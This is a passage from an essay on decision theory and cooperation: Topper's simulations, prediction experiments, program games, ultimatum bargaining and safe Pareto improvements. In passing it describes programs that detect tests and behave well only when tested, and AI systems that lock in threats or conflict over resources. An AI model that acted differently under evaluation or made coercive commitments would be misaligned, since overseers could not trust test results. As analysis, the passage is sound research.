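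These numbers depend on the payoffs. In an evenly split population, with payoffs scaled from 0 for being exploited to 1 for exploiting, the ratio must exceed 1/(C − D), where C is the value of mutual cooperation and D that of mutual defection. With Gauthier's payoffs this is 3. In the twins' game, where defecting adds only $1,000 to the $1,000,000 from mutual cooperation, it is about 1.002, so players need to tell cooperators from defectors only slightly better than chance. As with the hitchhiker's fare, predictions can be less accurate when the gain from defecting is small.

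### Simulated populations with noisy signals

Topper tested a similar disposition in a simulated population. His payoffs are 10 for exploiting, 7 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 1 for being exploited. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 9 gives Gauthier's payoffs, so the same inequality should apply.

The population had 10,000 agents of three types. Some always cooperated, some always defected (as a causal reasoner would in a single round), and the rest followed FDT. Before each game, an agent received a signal of her opponent's type. The signal was right 90% of the time and otherwise indicated either of the other two types with equal probability. In each generation, Topper paired the agents at random 100 times. He then copied 1% of them, favouring those with high payoffs, removed 1%, favouring those with low payoffs, and changed the type of 0.1% at random.

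An FDT agent who receives the signal "FDT" reasons that an opponent of her own type with the same signal will make the same choice, so she cooperates. She defects on either of the other signals, even against an unconditional cooperator, because that player's choice doesn't depend on hers. With equal numbers of each type, FDT agents averaged 6.8 points in the first generation, defectors 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1. FDT agents later dominated the population.

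Two FDT agents don't always recognise each other at the same time. If only one of them does, she cooperates and the other exploits her. But one agent's loss is then another's gain within the same group, and the inequality still holds for the group averages if p is the chance that one particular agent recognises the other. Once the unconditional cooperators have died out, the signal has to be at least this accurate for FDT agents to do better than defectors:

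| FDT agents' share of the population | Ratio p/q must exceed | Signal accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 85% |
| 25% | 5 | 71% |
| 50% | 3 | 60% |
| 75% | 2.3 | 54% |

When Topper set the accuracy at 60%, FDT agents never saw a benefit in cooperating, so they defected and spread no faster than the other defectors. At about 65%, which is close to what the inequality gives for an evenly split population, they eventually took over. FDT agents also did well in six runs with randomly chosen prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

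In another run, defectors began with a large majority, and FDT agents eventually won only because random mutation kept adding to their numbers. Without mutation, defectors continued to outnumber them by about nine to one. Topper reports that FDT agents began to cooperate with each other when the two groups were about equal. It isn't clear why they didn't start sooner, since with a 90% accurate signal the inequality holds once FDT agents make up about 6% of the population.

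Topper's second game was the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 in one box, $10,000 in the other and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. An FDT agent averages $9,910 and a causal reasoner $1,100, so FDT agents took over even when they appeared only by mutation. Topper then chose the prizes at random, along with a predictor accuracy between 50% and 100%. FDT agents quickly dominated three of the six runs, the lowest accuracy among them being 68.9%. When the predictor is too inaccurate for the given prizes, an FDT agent also takes both boxes and has no advantage.

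In the third game, each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and those closest to two thirds of the average score highest. Some players guess at random. An FDT agent assumes that all other FDT agents will guess the same number as she does. Topper's causal reasoners predict the random and FDT players but ignore the other causal reasoners. With equal numbers of all three types, the causal reasoners guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05. The FDT guess is exactly two thirds of the average. The population settled at about 78% FDT agents and 22% causal reasoners.

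We can learn little about causal decision theory from this last result. One guess in a crowd of 10,000 does not noticeably move the average, so a causal reasoner with correct beliefs about the other causal reasoners would also guess 21.05. Topper's causal reasoner loses because he does not let her form any beliefs about the others, which he acknowledges is a shallow way to model her.

The first two simulations have a different limitation, which is that they reward a policy regardless of the reasoning behind it. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents who cooperated with their own kind out of honour or habit would have spread just as fast, and so would Gauthier's constrained maximizers. Topper himself suggests that trustworthiness may have evolved in people in this way. The simulations therefore support the claim that such a disposition is beneficial if others can detect it, but they don't show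 that an agent needs FDT to have it.

### How well people predict strangers

In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan studied whether people meet Gauthier's condition. Strangers talked in groups of three for about half an hour. Each person then privately played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted their choices.

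Participants cooperated about 74% of the time. Their predictions of cooperation were right 81% of the time, and their predictions of defection were right 57% of the time. Random predictions of defection would have been right only about 26% of the time, so the participants could tell something about each other.

By these figures, their predictions were still only slightly more accurate than always predicting cooperation, with about 76% correct instead of 74%. The figures also imply that participants expected cooperation from about 89% of those who went on to cooperate and about 60% of those who went on to defect, a ratio of about 1.5. With 74% cooperators and Gauthier's payoffs, that ratio would have to exceed 2.4.

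So a person who cooperated with everyone she expected to cooperate would have earned less on average than a defector. She might do better by requiring stronger evidence before cooperating, or by cooperating only in games with more to gain. If mutual cooperation were worth 0.9 and mutual defection 0.1, a ratio of about 1.2 would be enough.

Later studies also found that people have a real but modest ability to predict cooperation. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We Can See Inside*, again found that strangers predicted each other's choices better than chance after meeting face to face, knowing that the game would follow. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, had people watch a television show in which two contestants play a prisoner's dilemma for a cash prize. On average, viewers put the chance of cooperation only 7 percentage points higher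 for contestants who cooperated than for those who defected. This is a harder test than a friendly conversation, because viewers can't question the contestants and the contestants stand to gain a lot of money by being believed.

These results suggest that people predict strangers far less accurately than the driver in the desert, who is right 99% of the time. Friends and colleagues presumably know each other better, but they also expect to meet again, which gives even a straightforward maximizer a reason to cooperate.

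### The advantage of faking

Critics of Gauthier object that if someone benefits from being a constrained maximizer because others will cooperate, she would benefit even more from passing for one and defecting. If a pretender convinces cooperators with probability f, her average payoff is 1/3 + 2rf/3. Sincere cooperators average only 1/3 + rp/3 even if they are never exploited, so she does better than they do whenever f is more than half of p, that is, whenever she is believed more than half as often as they are.

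Topper's simulation leaves out deception, since each type sends signals that match what it is. Suppose a new type sent the same signals as an FDT agent but always defected. In a population that was almost entirely FDT agents, it would earn 9.4 points per game, while the FDT agents would earn 6.7. It would spread until the signals were little help in predicting who would cooperate.

Gauthier's defence is that people are translucent, so pretence often fails, and that constrained maximizers have good reason to get better at spotting it, though pretenders have just as good a reason to get better at pretending. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), Frank supported this defence by arguing that emotions such as guilt and sympathy produce signs that are hard to fake. He still expected a mixture of cooperators and defectors to persist, because checking people takes effort, and when defectors are rare,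 few people will bother, which lets defectors become more common again.

The objection is about what others can observe, so it stands even if a rational disposition makes the acts that follow from it rational. An FDT agent cannot plan to fake cooperativeness if the other players would see through the plan. If they would see only her outward behavior, then under FDT she should act cooperative and defect, unless enough of them are deciding in the same way.

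### When a change of policy leaves no trace

Duclaux and colleagues proved a theorem about look-alike programs that describes the case in which faking always works. If both players have "undetectable deviations", the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program she might submit and anything it might learn about her opponent, there is another program that looks the same to the opponent and performs whatever act she likes.

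To prove this, suppose that two programs are in equilibrium but one player isn't making her best reply to the other's act. She could switch to a program that makes the best reply and looks the same to the other program. The other program would receive the same information and so act as before, and she would gain by switching. But nobody can gain by switching in an equilibrium, so both players must already be making their best replies, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both defect.

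This does not require the players to be strangers. One may know the other's history, her tastes and most of her code. But this knowledge supports cooperation only if it would have been different had she been going to defect. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a player who tests the other's program on sample inputs. If the program can tell the real game from a test, it can behave perfectly on every sample and still defect in the real game. An employer who leaves cash on a desk to test an applicant's honesty has the same problem if the applicant can guess that it is a test.

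Duclaux and colleagues study the degrees of transparency between this case and fully readable code. They give each program a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program it might be facing. A program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, its level of caution. Such a program loses the complete protection that a proof gives, because it may have proofs about its most probable opponents and then face a different one.

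They reused the eight programs from their earlier tournament, gave each program a signal about which opponent it faced, and measured transparency as the fraction of its uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. They tested two kinds of signal, one that made programs with similar behavior hard to tell apart and one that did so for programs with similar code.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With a caution level of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. Below such thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling and cooperated only some of the time.

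More cautious programs needed more transparency. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for those based on code. At a level of 1, where programs require certainty, only complete transparency was enough. Caution protects a program from defectors but also makes it turn down cooperators it can't identify.

The exact thresholds are specific to this set of eight programs. They also depend on an assumption about the unsolved problem of proof lengths mentioned above. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold at which it began. Duclaux and colleagues don't claim that more transparency always helps, and they leave open whether every outcome that players can sustain at one level of transparency remains possible at a higher level.

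### Strategies that a language model interprets

Written promises and company policies are usually in ordinary language, which readers may interpret differently. Glass built his tournament around such texts, with the language model Claude Opus 4.6 as judge. In each turn a player could share $60 equally or keep it. Glass valued the money on a logarithmic scale, so each extra dollar counted for less.

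Over the two turns, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. A player gets 7.55 if only the other shares, 6.87 if both share, 4.11 if neither does and 3.43 if only she shares. Cooperation is much easier to sustain here than with Gauthier's payoffs. In a population split evenly between cooperators and defectors, cooperators would have to recognise each other only about 1.5 times as often as defectors exploited them.

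A player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as she loses by giving one. If others mistake her strategy for a selfish one, she therefore loses about five times as much as she does by sharing with someone who won't share with her. Like the honest hitchhiker, she should worry more about being misread than about misreading others, so she has good reason to write her strategy clearly.

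Two other language models judged the same strategies and agreed with the first on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. The five decisions on which the models differed involved borderline questions, such as whether a player who shares with anyone who seems kind is supporting exploiters. Interpretation therefore caused little error here, though the nine strategies were short and their authors had no reason to be obscure.

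Two conditionally cooperative strategies failed to cooperate even though each read the other correctly. The second-placed strategy, Cooperation Coalition, refuses to share with exploiters or with anyone who shares with them. The third, Chivalry, treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Cooperation Coalition would refuse to share with someone who always shares, because that person also shares with exploiters. Chivalry therefore refuses to share with Cooperation Coalition, which refuses in return.

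Glass also simulated populations in which successful strategies became more common. About 80% of 2,000 random starting points led to a population of Cooperation Coalition, Mirror and a similar conditional cooperator. The other 20% led to Chivalry, Mirror and several more generous strategies. Nearly everyone shared with everyone else in both cases, so which of the two norms survived had almost no effect on how much players shared.

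Glass attributes these results to strategies that others can read, and thinks the results favour functional over causal decision theory. But the texts were as binding as submitted programs. No player could publish Mirror's text and then keep the money, so a causal reasoner could choose Mirror too. The tournament therefore shows what happens when readers may misunderstand an honest text, but it doesn't cover players who publish a strategy they don't intend to follow.

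### Similarity without prediction

Players might also cooperate without reading each other if they are alike enough to expect to make the same choice. The twins are the extreme case. For players who are less alike, let m be the probability that they make the same choice. With Topper's payoffs, the expected payoff is 7m + 1(1 − m) = 1 + 6m for cooperating and 4m + 10(1 − m) = 10 − 6m for defecting. Cooperating is better when 12m > 9, or m > 0.75. In Topper's example, the players match 80% of the time, so the expected payoff is 5.8 for cooperating and 5.2 for defecting.

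A high rate of matching does not by itself make cooperation the better choice. Suppose that 90% of people defect and everyone decides independently. Two players will match 82% of the time, but a player who cooperates will still meet a defector 90% of the time and average 1.6 points, while one who defects averages 4.6. With these payoffs, a player does better on average by cooperating only if the other player is more than 50 percentage points likelier to cooperate when she cooperates than when she defects. The driver who gives everyone a lift likewise has a good record without distinguishing between passengers.

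In *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study games in which each player submits a policy, and each policy receives a single number that measures how different the two policies are. They prove that this number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the other side's code.

An example shows how so little information can be enough. Suppose, as in the earlier program game, that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3. Each player's policy is a threshold. Each player observes the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 0.1, drawn separately for each player, and cooperates if this observed difference is no greater than their own threshold. If both thresholds are 0.1, both players always cooperate.

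Suppose one player lowers her threshold to 0.09, hoping to defect a little more often. The gap between the policies is now 0.01. She cooperates only if her error is at most 0.08, which happens 80% of the time, and her defections raise her average payoff by 0.2. The other player cooperates only if her own error is at most 0.09, which happens 90% of the time, and her defections lower the first player's average payoff by 0.3. The first player therefore loses 0.1 on average, because the other player can see the difference between their policies and cooperates less often.

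Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks to play such games. The networks could learn to cooperate, especially when they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against randomly generated opponents.

A causal reasoner can accept this kind of cooperation because changing her policy changes the number the other player sees. The players must be able to observe how similar their policies are and must keep them fixed after the comparison, so the policies are again much like submitted programs.

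In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues (2025) consider players whose similarity nobody measures. Their idealised agents are part of the world they are learning about, whereas most theories of learning place the agent outside it. The agents therefore have to predict their own actions as well as everything else they will observe. An agent is uncertain which algorithm it is running, and each of its actions is evidence about which one it is. If it thinks that others may be running something similar, it can learn about their choices from its own.

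Meulemans and colleagues show that such agents can cooperate where the usual agents cannot. In a prisoner's dilemma, two of them may each expect that if they cooperate, the other will too, even though no signal passes between them. This reasoning is closer to EDT than to FDT, because the agent treats its own act as evidence of what the other will do. It therefore raises the familiar question of whether a learned correlation will still hold once the agent uses it to decide.

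### How far an unlike agent's choice depends on one's own

An evidential reasoner needs only the probabilities in the last section, but an FDT agent needs to know how much of the match between two players' choices comes from their dependence on the same procedure. The FDT agent gives no weight to a match that exists only because both players happened to have a good breakfast.

The prisoner's dilemma is easy to analyze when the players are exact copies or have nothing in common, but most people fall somewhere in between. Suppose Anna calculates the expected value of every option, while Ben follows a rule of thumb. They have made the same choice in 80% of similar games. Anna now asks what Ben would do if her procedure's answer were "cooperate".

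One reply is that they use different procedures, so Ben's choice doesn't depend on hers and she should defect. Another is that the 80% record measures the dependence, so she should cooperate. But that means reasoning from the correlation alone, as an evidential reasoner does, which FDT was meant to avoid. A third reply is that, described more abstractly, both are deciding whether to trust a stranger in a game with these payoffs. On that description they are running the same procedure, and her reason to cooperate is as strong as a twin's.

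FDT has no agreed rule for choosing among these descriptions. The choice is not a detail, because it decides whether she cooperates.

The difficulty comes from the impossible supposition that FDT relies on, here that a procedure that in fact answers "defect" answers "cooperate". Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible first half a counterpossible. The usual account of "if P were true, Q would be true", due mostly to David Lewis, considers the possible worlds most like ours in which P is true and asks whether Q is also true there. There is no possible world in which a fixed calculation has a different result, so the account makes every counterpossible true, including both "if I cooperated, Ben would cooperate" and "if I cooperated, Ben would defect". DIMCID has much the same problem when it relies on ordinary logical implication.

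Causal questions are easier to settle because people can experiment. Researchers can test whether a drug cures a disease by giving it to some patients and not to others, but nobody can make a mathematical function return a different value to see what else changes. Editing Anna's procedure so that it cooperates creates a different procedure, and what Ben does next is no evidence about how his choice was related to the original.

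Topper says the biggest open problem in FDT is the lack of any method for detecting such dependence from data. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed methods for inferring causal relations from statistics, but researchers have no equivalent for logical relations. Topper suggests that neural networks might learn to find them, though he doesn't say how anyone would check that the networks had found dependence and not just correlation.

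In his own simulation, Topper had to assume an answer to this question. His FDT agents expect another FDT agent to choose as they do only if both have received the same signal. As a result, an agent who receives the signal "defector" still defects, even when the whole population follows FDT and everyone knows it. Topper admits that this is peculiar, since the agent is certain that the signal is wrong. He would prefer agents with the same beliefs to make the same choice, however they arrived at those beliefs. That would fix this case, but it would not help Anna decide what to expect from Ben.

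The problem is much less serious when the other party is trying to predict the agent. The driver in the desert doesn't have to resemble the traveller, and observers can measure how much her choice depends on his policy by comparing how often she believes honest travellers with how often she believes dishonest ones.

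## The ultimatum game and the division of a gain

When two parties divide a gain, they must settle how much each gets, and each would like the other to adapt. This conflict doesn't arise between the hitchhiker and the driver, who don't bargain over the fare, or in a prisoner's dilemma, where both players can aim at mutual cooperation.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of $10. If she accepts, they divide the money as he proposed. If she refuses, neither gets anything. They play once, and nobody else learns what they did.

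A responder who reasons causally accepts any offer above zero, because refusing can only lose her money. A proposer who knows this offers her one cent and keeps $9.99. But if he knows that a responder would refuse anything less than $5, he offers her $5, since he would rather keep $5 than get nothing. She doesn't need a contract that penalises her for accepting less, and if he predicts her correctly, she never has to refuse an offer.

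The proposer doesn't have to be certain that the responder would refuse a low offer. Suppose he thinks she would refuse anything less than $5 with probability s, and would otherwise accept a cent. Offering $5 leaves him with $5, while offering a cent leaves him with about (1 − s) × $10 on average, so he offers $5 if s is above one half. If she insists on some other amount t, s must be above t/10. A responder who wants $9 therefore has to convince him that she is at least 90% likely to refuse less, so the more she demands, the more legible her policy has to be.

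This reasoning does not favour an equal division. If the proposer can predict the responder's policy perfectly and always adapts to it, the responder's best policy is to refuse anything below $9.99.

### How much of an offer comes from expected refusal

People usually offer far more than a cent. In *An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) had 21 pairs of students divide sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Seven proposers offered exactly half, and the average offer was a little over a third.

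Proposers might make such offers because they are generous or because they expect responders to reject smaller ones. In the dictator game, the second player cannot refuse, so only generosity would explain an offer. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues compared the two games under the same procedure in *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments* (1994). When they paid the players real money, offers were significantly higher in the ultimatum game, whether the sum to be divided was $5 or $10. They concluded that a concern for fairness alone could not explain proposers' offers.

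Reviews of many experiments suggest how much ultimatum and dictator offers differ. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and that responders refused about 16% of offers. Engel (2011), in *Dictator Games*, found that dictators gave away about 28%. With $10 to divide, these averages are $4.00 and $2.80, so the prospect of refusal would account for $1.20, or 30% of the average ultimatum offer. This is only an approximation, because the two averages come from different experiments with different players.

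Responders in these games turn down real money with no device forcing them to. Many of them may simply resent a low offer, even though their refusals look like follow-through on a policy. A causal reasoner with the same feelings would also refuse, as with gratitude in the hitchhiker's case. The experiments are good evidence that predictable refusals raise offers, but they don't show whether someone who cared only about the money could rationally refuse.

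### When both sides are predictable

The responder who holds out for $5 succeeds because the proposer adapts to her. Suppose instead that everyone knows the proposer offers $1 and never more, whatever he expects the responder to do. If she adapts, she takes the $1. His policy is as predictable as hers was, and it works for the same reason. If he meets a responder who never accepts less than $5, both get nothing, like the house buyer and seller whose limits didn't overlap.

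So predictability alone doesn't settle who adapts, and neither does asking what each player would have wanted to commit to. Provided that the other would adapt, the proposer would have wanted to commit to offering a cent, and the responder to refusing anything below $9.99.

The difficulty is easier to see in a game that John Nash introduced in 1953. Two players each write down a demand at the same time. If the demands total $10 or less, each player gets what she asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

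Suppose one player demands $7 and the other $3. Either player would get less by asking for less, and nothing by asking for more, because the total would then exceed $10. Neither can gain by changing only her own demand, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works for every division of the full $10, from $9.99 and one cent to $5 each. Two demands of $10 are also an equilibrium, because neither player can get anything by changing her demand alone. As with the programs in the folk theorem, there are so many equilibria that we can't predict the outcome just by knowing it will be one of them.

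FDT does give an answer when the players are exact twins in identical positions. Whatever one demands, the other demands too, so a demand of d gives each player d dollars if d is at most 5 and nothing if it is higher. Both therefore demand $5. But this relies on their positions being identical as well as on their shared reasoning. If one player is poorer, did more of the work, or could make less use of the money, the same procedure may output different demands for the two positions, and something has to determine those demands.

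### Two standards of fairness

Game theorists have proposed several rules for dividing a gain. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) introduced the best known, the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the division that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without a deal. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed instead that each player's gain be proportional to the most she could have gained from any deal that left the other no worse off than without one.

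The two rules agree when the players' positions are symmetric, but they can differ otherwise. Suppose Clara and Dan divide $10 and value only the dollars they keep, but a creditor would seize anything Dan receives above $6.

- The Nash solution gives each of them $5, since no other division has a product above 25. Dan's limit makes no difference because the best division doesn't reach it.
- On the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the limit matters. Clara could have gained at most $10 and Dan at most $6, so they divide the money in the ratio 10 to 6. Clara gets $6.25 and Dan gets $3.75.

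Both rules are reasonable. Nash required that removing options the players wouldn't have chosen not change the result. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this with the requirement that a player never lose when the possibilities improve in her favour. If Clara demands what the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives her and Dan demands what Nash's rule gives him, their demands add up to $11.25 and both leave with nothing, even though each asked only for what they consider a fair share.

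Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* describes a much worse version of this. Two AI systems each decide early on to punish severely anyone who bullies them. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash solution is bullying, and the other thinks the same about the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into war. Neither wanted to exploit anyone, and each made its decision to protect itself from exploitation.

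Very intelligent agents may not all arrive at the same rule. Macé and colleagues (2024) argue in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that there may be no single rational way to act in such a game, and that even extremely capable agents may start from different beliefs or simplify their reasoning in different ways. The example of Clara and Dan supports this, since the difference between their demands doesn't come from a mistake in reasoning.

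### Refusing just often enough

An agent who always accepts what the other side thinks fair gives others a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favor them, but if she never accepts it, she will get nothing from people who honestly disagree with her. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposed a policy between these two, in which an agent is willing to accept an unfair bargain only if the other party also does worse than he would have under the fair one.

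Yudkowsky's example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma between agents who can read each other's code. Each gets 12 points if both cooperate throughout and 8 if both defect throughout. One agent says he will cooperate in only three rounds and wants the other to cooperate in all four, which would give him 14 points and her 9. Yudkowsky thinks she should refuse, even though she would get only 8 from mutual defection, because agents who knew she would accept this bargain would never offer her 12. But she can accept a bargain that gives her 10 and him 11, because he still gets less than 12 and so gains nothing by insisting on his own idea of fairness.

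In the ultimatum game, a responder can apply the same principle by accepting unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose she thinks $5 each is fair, and the proposer keeps $6 and offers her $4. If she accepts with probability 5/6, he gets $5 on average, the same as he would get from a fair offer. If she accepts with a probability just under 5/6, he gets slightly less. In general, if he keeps x dollars, where x is more than 5, she accepts with a probability just under 5/x. The table gives the averages, ignoring the small reduction.

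| Proposer keeps | She accepts with probability | His average | Her average | Average loss to both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 83.3% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

If the proposer had instead bound himself to keep $6 and the responder had bound herself to accept no less than $5, they would have lost the whole $10 every time. With the probabilistic policy, the same disagreement costs them $1.67 on average, a sixth as much. Larger disagreements cost more. If each thought $8 was their own fair share, the responder would consider $2 fair for the proposer and accept an offer of $2 only a quarter of the time. They would lose $7.50 on average.

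How far below 5/6 a responder should set her probability of accepting depends on how other responders behave. One comment under Yudkowsky's post notes that if refusals leave an unfair proposer no worse off on average than a fair one, a single exploitable agent in the population makes unfair offers worthwhile. Suppose some responders always accept $4. If all the others accept it with probability 0.83, a proposer who keeps $6 averages $4.98 against them, and he gains by making unfair offers once about 2% of responders always accept. If the others accept with probability 0.8, he gains only when more than a sixth of responders always accept. Accepting with probability 0.8 instead of 0.83 costs a responder about 12 cents per unfair offer.

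Stuart Armstrong suggested in the comments that each party should get what the other considers fair for them. The responder thinks $5 is fair for the proposer, so he gets $5. He thinks $4 is fair for her, so she gets $4, and they throw away the remaining $1. This costs less than refusing a sixth of the time, and he does no worse. However, he would still get $5 if he claimed that $0 was fair for her. Another commenter objected that an agent who was slightly spiteful or made small errors could then leave her with nothing at no cost to himself. Under Yudkowsky's policy, each step away from what she considers fair costs him something.

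### What the policy leaves open

The responder still has to follow through on her policy. Once the proposer has offered her $4, refusing loses her $4, whether she is following a fixed threshold or a random draw with a one-in-six chance of refusal. A causal reasoner would ignore the draw and accept. FDT gives her a reason to keep to the policy, but that reason can be disputed in the same way as the reason for paying the driver.

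Her policy is also harder for others to read than a fixed minimum. If she accepts $4 once, a proposer cannot tell whether she accepts $4 with probability 5/6 or would accept any offer. To find out, he would need a long record of her choices or access to the reasoning behind them. If he thinks she always accepts, he will keep offering $4.

She must also account for the proposer's alternatives, as Yudkowsky notes. If the proposer could respond to a refusal by taking the same $10 to a second responder with the same policy, the chance that one of them would accept $4 would be 35/36. He would then average $5.83 by offering $4, so each responder would have to refuse more often.

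The most serious gap is that the policy provides no way to determine what is fair. Yudkowsky openly assumes a "magical solution" that supplies the fair point, and asks only how an agent should use it. The problem looks easier than it is when the gain is money, because both players can count the same dollars. But what matters to each player is how much they value the outcome, and there is no natural common scale for comparing one person's values with another's.

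Yudkowsky argues that agents would still have an incentive to be reasonable, because an agent with a more self-serving idea of fairness does worse against any fixed strategy of this kind. That is true against a proposer who always offers $5. But a responder who sincerely believes that $8 is her fair share can follow the same policy, and a proposer who adapts to her will offer $8. Agents who expect others to adapt therefore still have a reason to start with a high idea of their fair share.

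*Cooperative Oracles* gives a more formal version, in which each player has a "fair set" of outcomes that she doesn't regard as exploiting her. This makes the policy more precise, but the players still need to have their fair sets before they bargain.

### Making a clash of demands less costly

Another approach leaves the disagreement about shares alone and tries to reduce the damage it does. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, ask how two parties can change their instructions to the people who bargain for them so that neither party can end up worse off, however the bargaining would have gone. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. (A Pareto improvement is a change that makes nobody worse off and, usually, somebody better off.)

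In one example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or leave it to the other side, and whether to raise an army. A country without an army loses 5 if the other side has one, so both commissions would normally raise an army. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war.

The countries can instead instruct their commissions to leave the army at home and only choose whether to demand the desert. Each commission must also treat a clash between two unarmed demands as though it were as bad as a war. The results for the countries are:

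| What the commissions do | With armies | Under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each | 1 each |
| Only one demands it | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 2 for that country, 0 for the other |
| Neither demands it | 1 each | 1 each |

The commissions face the same choice as before, because they assign −3 to a clash in both cases. If they would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands, which do no harm. If one side would have yielded, it still yields. Neither country is worse off either way, so nobody has to estimate how likely war was.

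One can still calculate the gain for a particular case. In the symmetric equilibrium of the original game, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war occurs in one case out of 16. Each country averages 0.75 in that equilibrium, compared with 1 under the new instructions.

The artificial penalty keeps the commissions as cautious as they were before. If they were instead disarmed and told the truth about unarmed clashes, each would do better by demanding the desert whatever the other did, so both would demand it and each country would get 1. A country whose commission would otherwise have won the desert unopposed would have lost 1 by agreeing, so this change isn't safe in Oesterheld and Conitzer's sense.

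The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the commissions. They must never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and they must play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer call these assumptions very weak, which seems fair for commissions that see only the payoffs. A commission made up of people might not meet the second, since it might take more risks if it knew the −3 was artificial.

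The instructions must also be public and binding, and each must apply only if the other country gives the same one. Otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour and gain 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the situation as a game with bilateral precommitment, so their result shows what commitments can achieve without offering a substitute for them.

### Programs that renegotiate

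Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the parties can't put probabilities on what their representatives will do. Most bargainers do have such expectations, and optimistic expectations can lead them into conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates this with two people whose AI assistants each choose one of three meeting times. The two meet only if the assistants choose the same time. The first time is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they don't meet, both get 0.

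Each assistant submits a program that can read the other program's code. If each side thinks the other's program will probably yield to one that always insists, both submit programs that always insist, and no meeting takes place. Being able to read each other's code doesn't help, because by the time the programs run, neither can change its demand.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage, in which programs can renegotiate. A renegotiating program first computes the result that the two original programs would produce. If both sides could do better, and the other program also renegotiates, it proposes a result that is better for both. If the two proposals differ, both programs keep the original result.

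The parties may disagree about the improvement just as they disagreed about the meeting. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by having each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both sides.

Their main result concerns which outcomes a player can safely include. It starts from the lowest payoff she could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In the meeting example, each person's lowest payoff is 1, from agreeing to the other's favourite time. After a clash, the first person's program can accept every outcome that gives the second person exactly 1 and the first person at least 1, including outcomes reached by lottery. The second person's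 program can do the same with the roles reversed. The only outcome in both sets gives each person 1, so they meet at the third time.

Neither person has encouraged the other to bargain harder. The second person gets 1 from the first person's offer and could have had 1 by giving in. Under DiGiovanni and colleagues' assumptions, no player ever expects to lose by including these outcomes, so both can include them and be sure of getting at least what they would have got by conceding fully.

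This guarantee helps a great deal when conflict destroys things that neither side was bargaining over, as a war does, but it doesn't help in the plain demand game. The efficient divisions of $10 include one that gives a player nothing, so her guaranteed minimum is $0, which is also what she gets when the demands clash. If a clash also cost each player $3 in legal fees, the guarantee would save them the fees but still wouldn't guarantee either of them any of the $10.

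Yudkowsky's policy recovers part of the $10, but only for an agent who already has an idea of what is fair. The guarantee needs no agreement about fairness, but it ensures only the result of conceding. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that it can't ensure more in general, because in any game where the players' interests partly conflict, some beliefs would lead them to get no more than this minimum, even if they could renegotiate repeatedly.

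### Whether agents would agree to it

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which is mainly concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems that can make binding commitments. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

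They could try to avoid this by promising to withdraw the demand if it clashed with another. DiGiovanni observes that each might still keep its demand unconditional, for fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more. A safe Pareto improvement keeps the demands and changes only what happens when they clash. In one of his examples, one system demands half of the influence over a successor's values, while the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but when these clash, each tries to seize control without the device, which is still a conflict but a much less destructive one.

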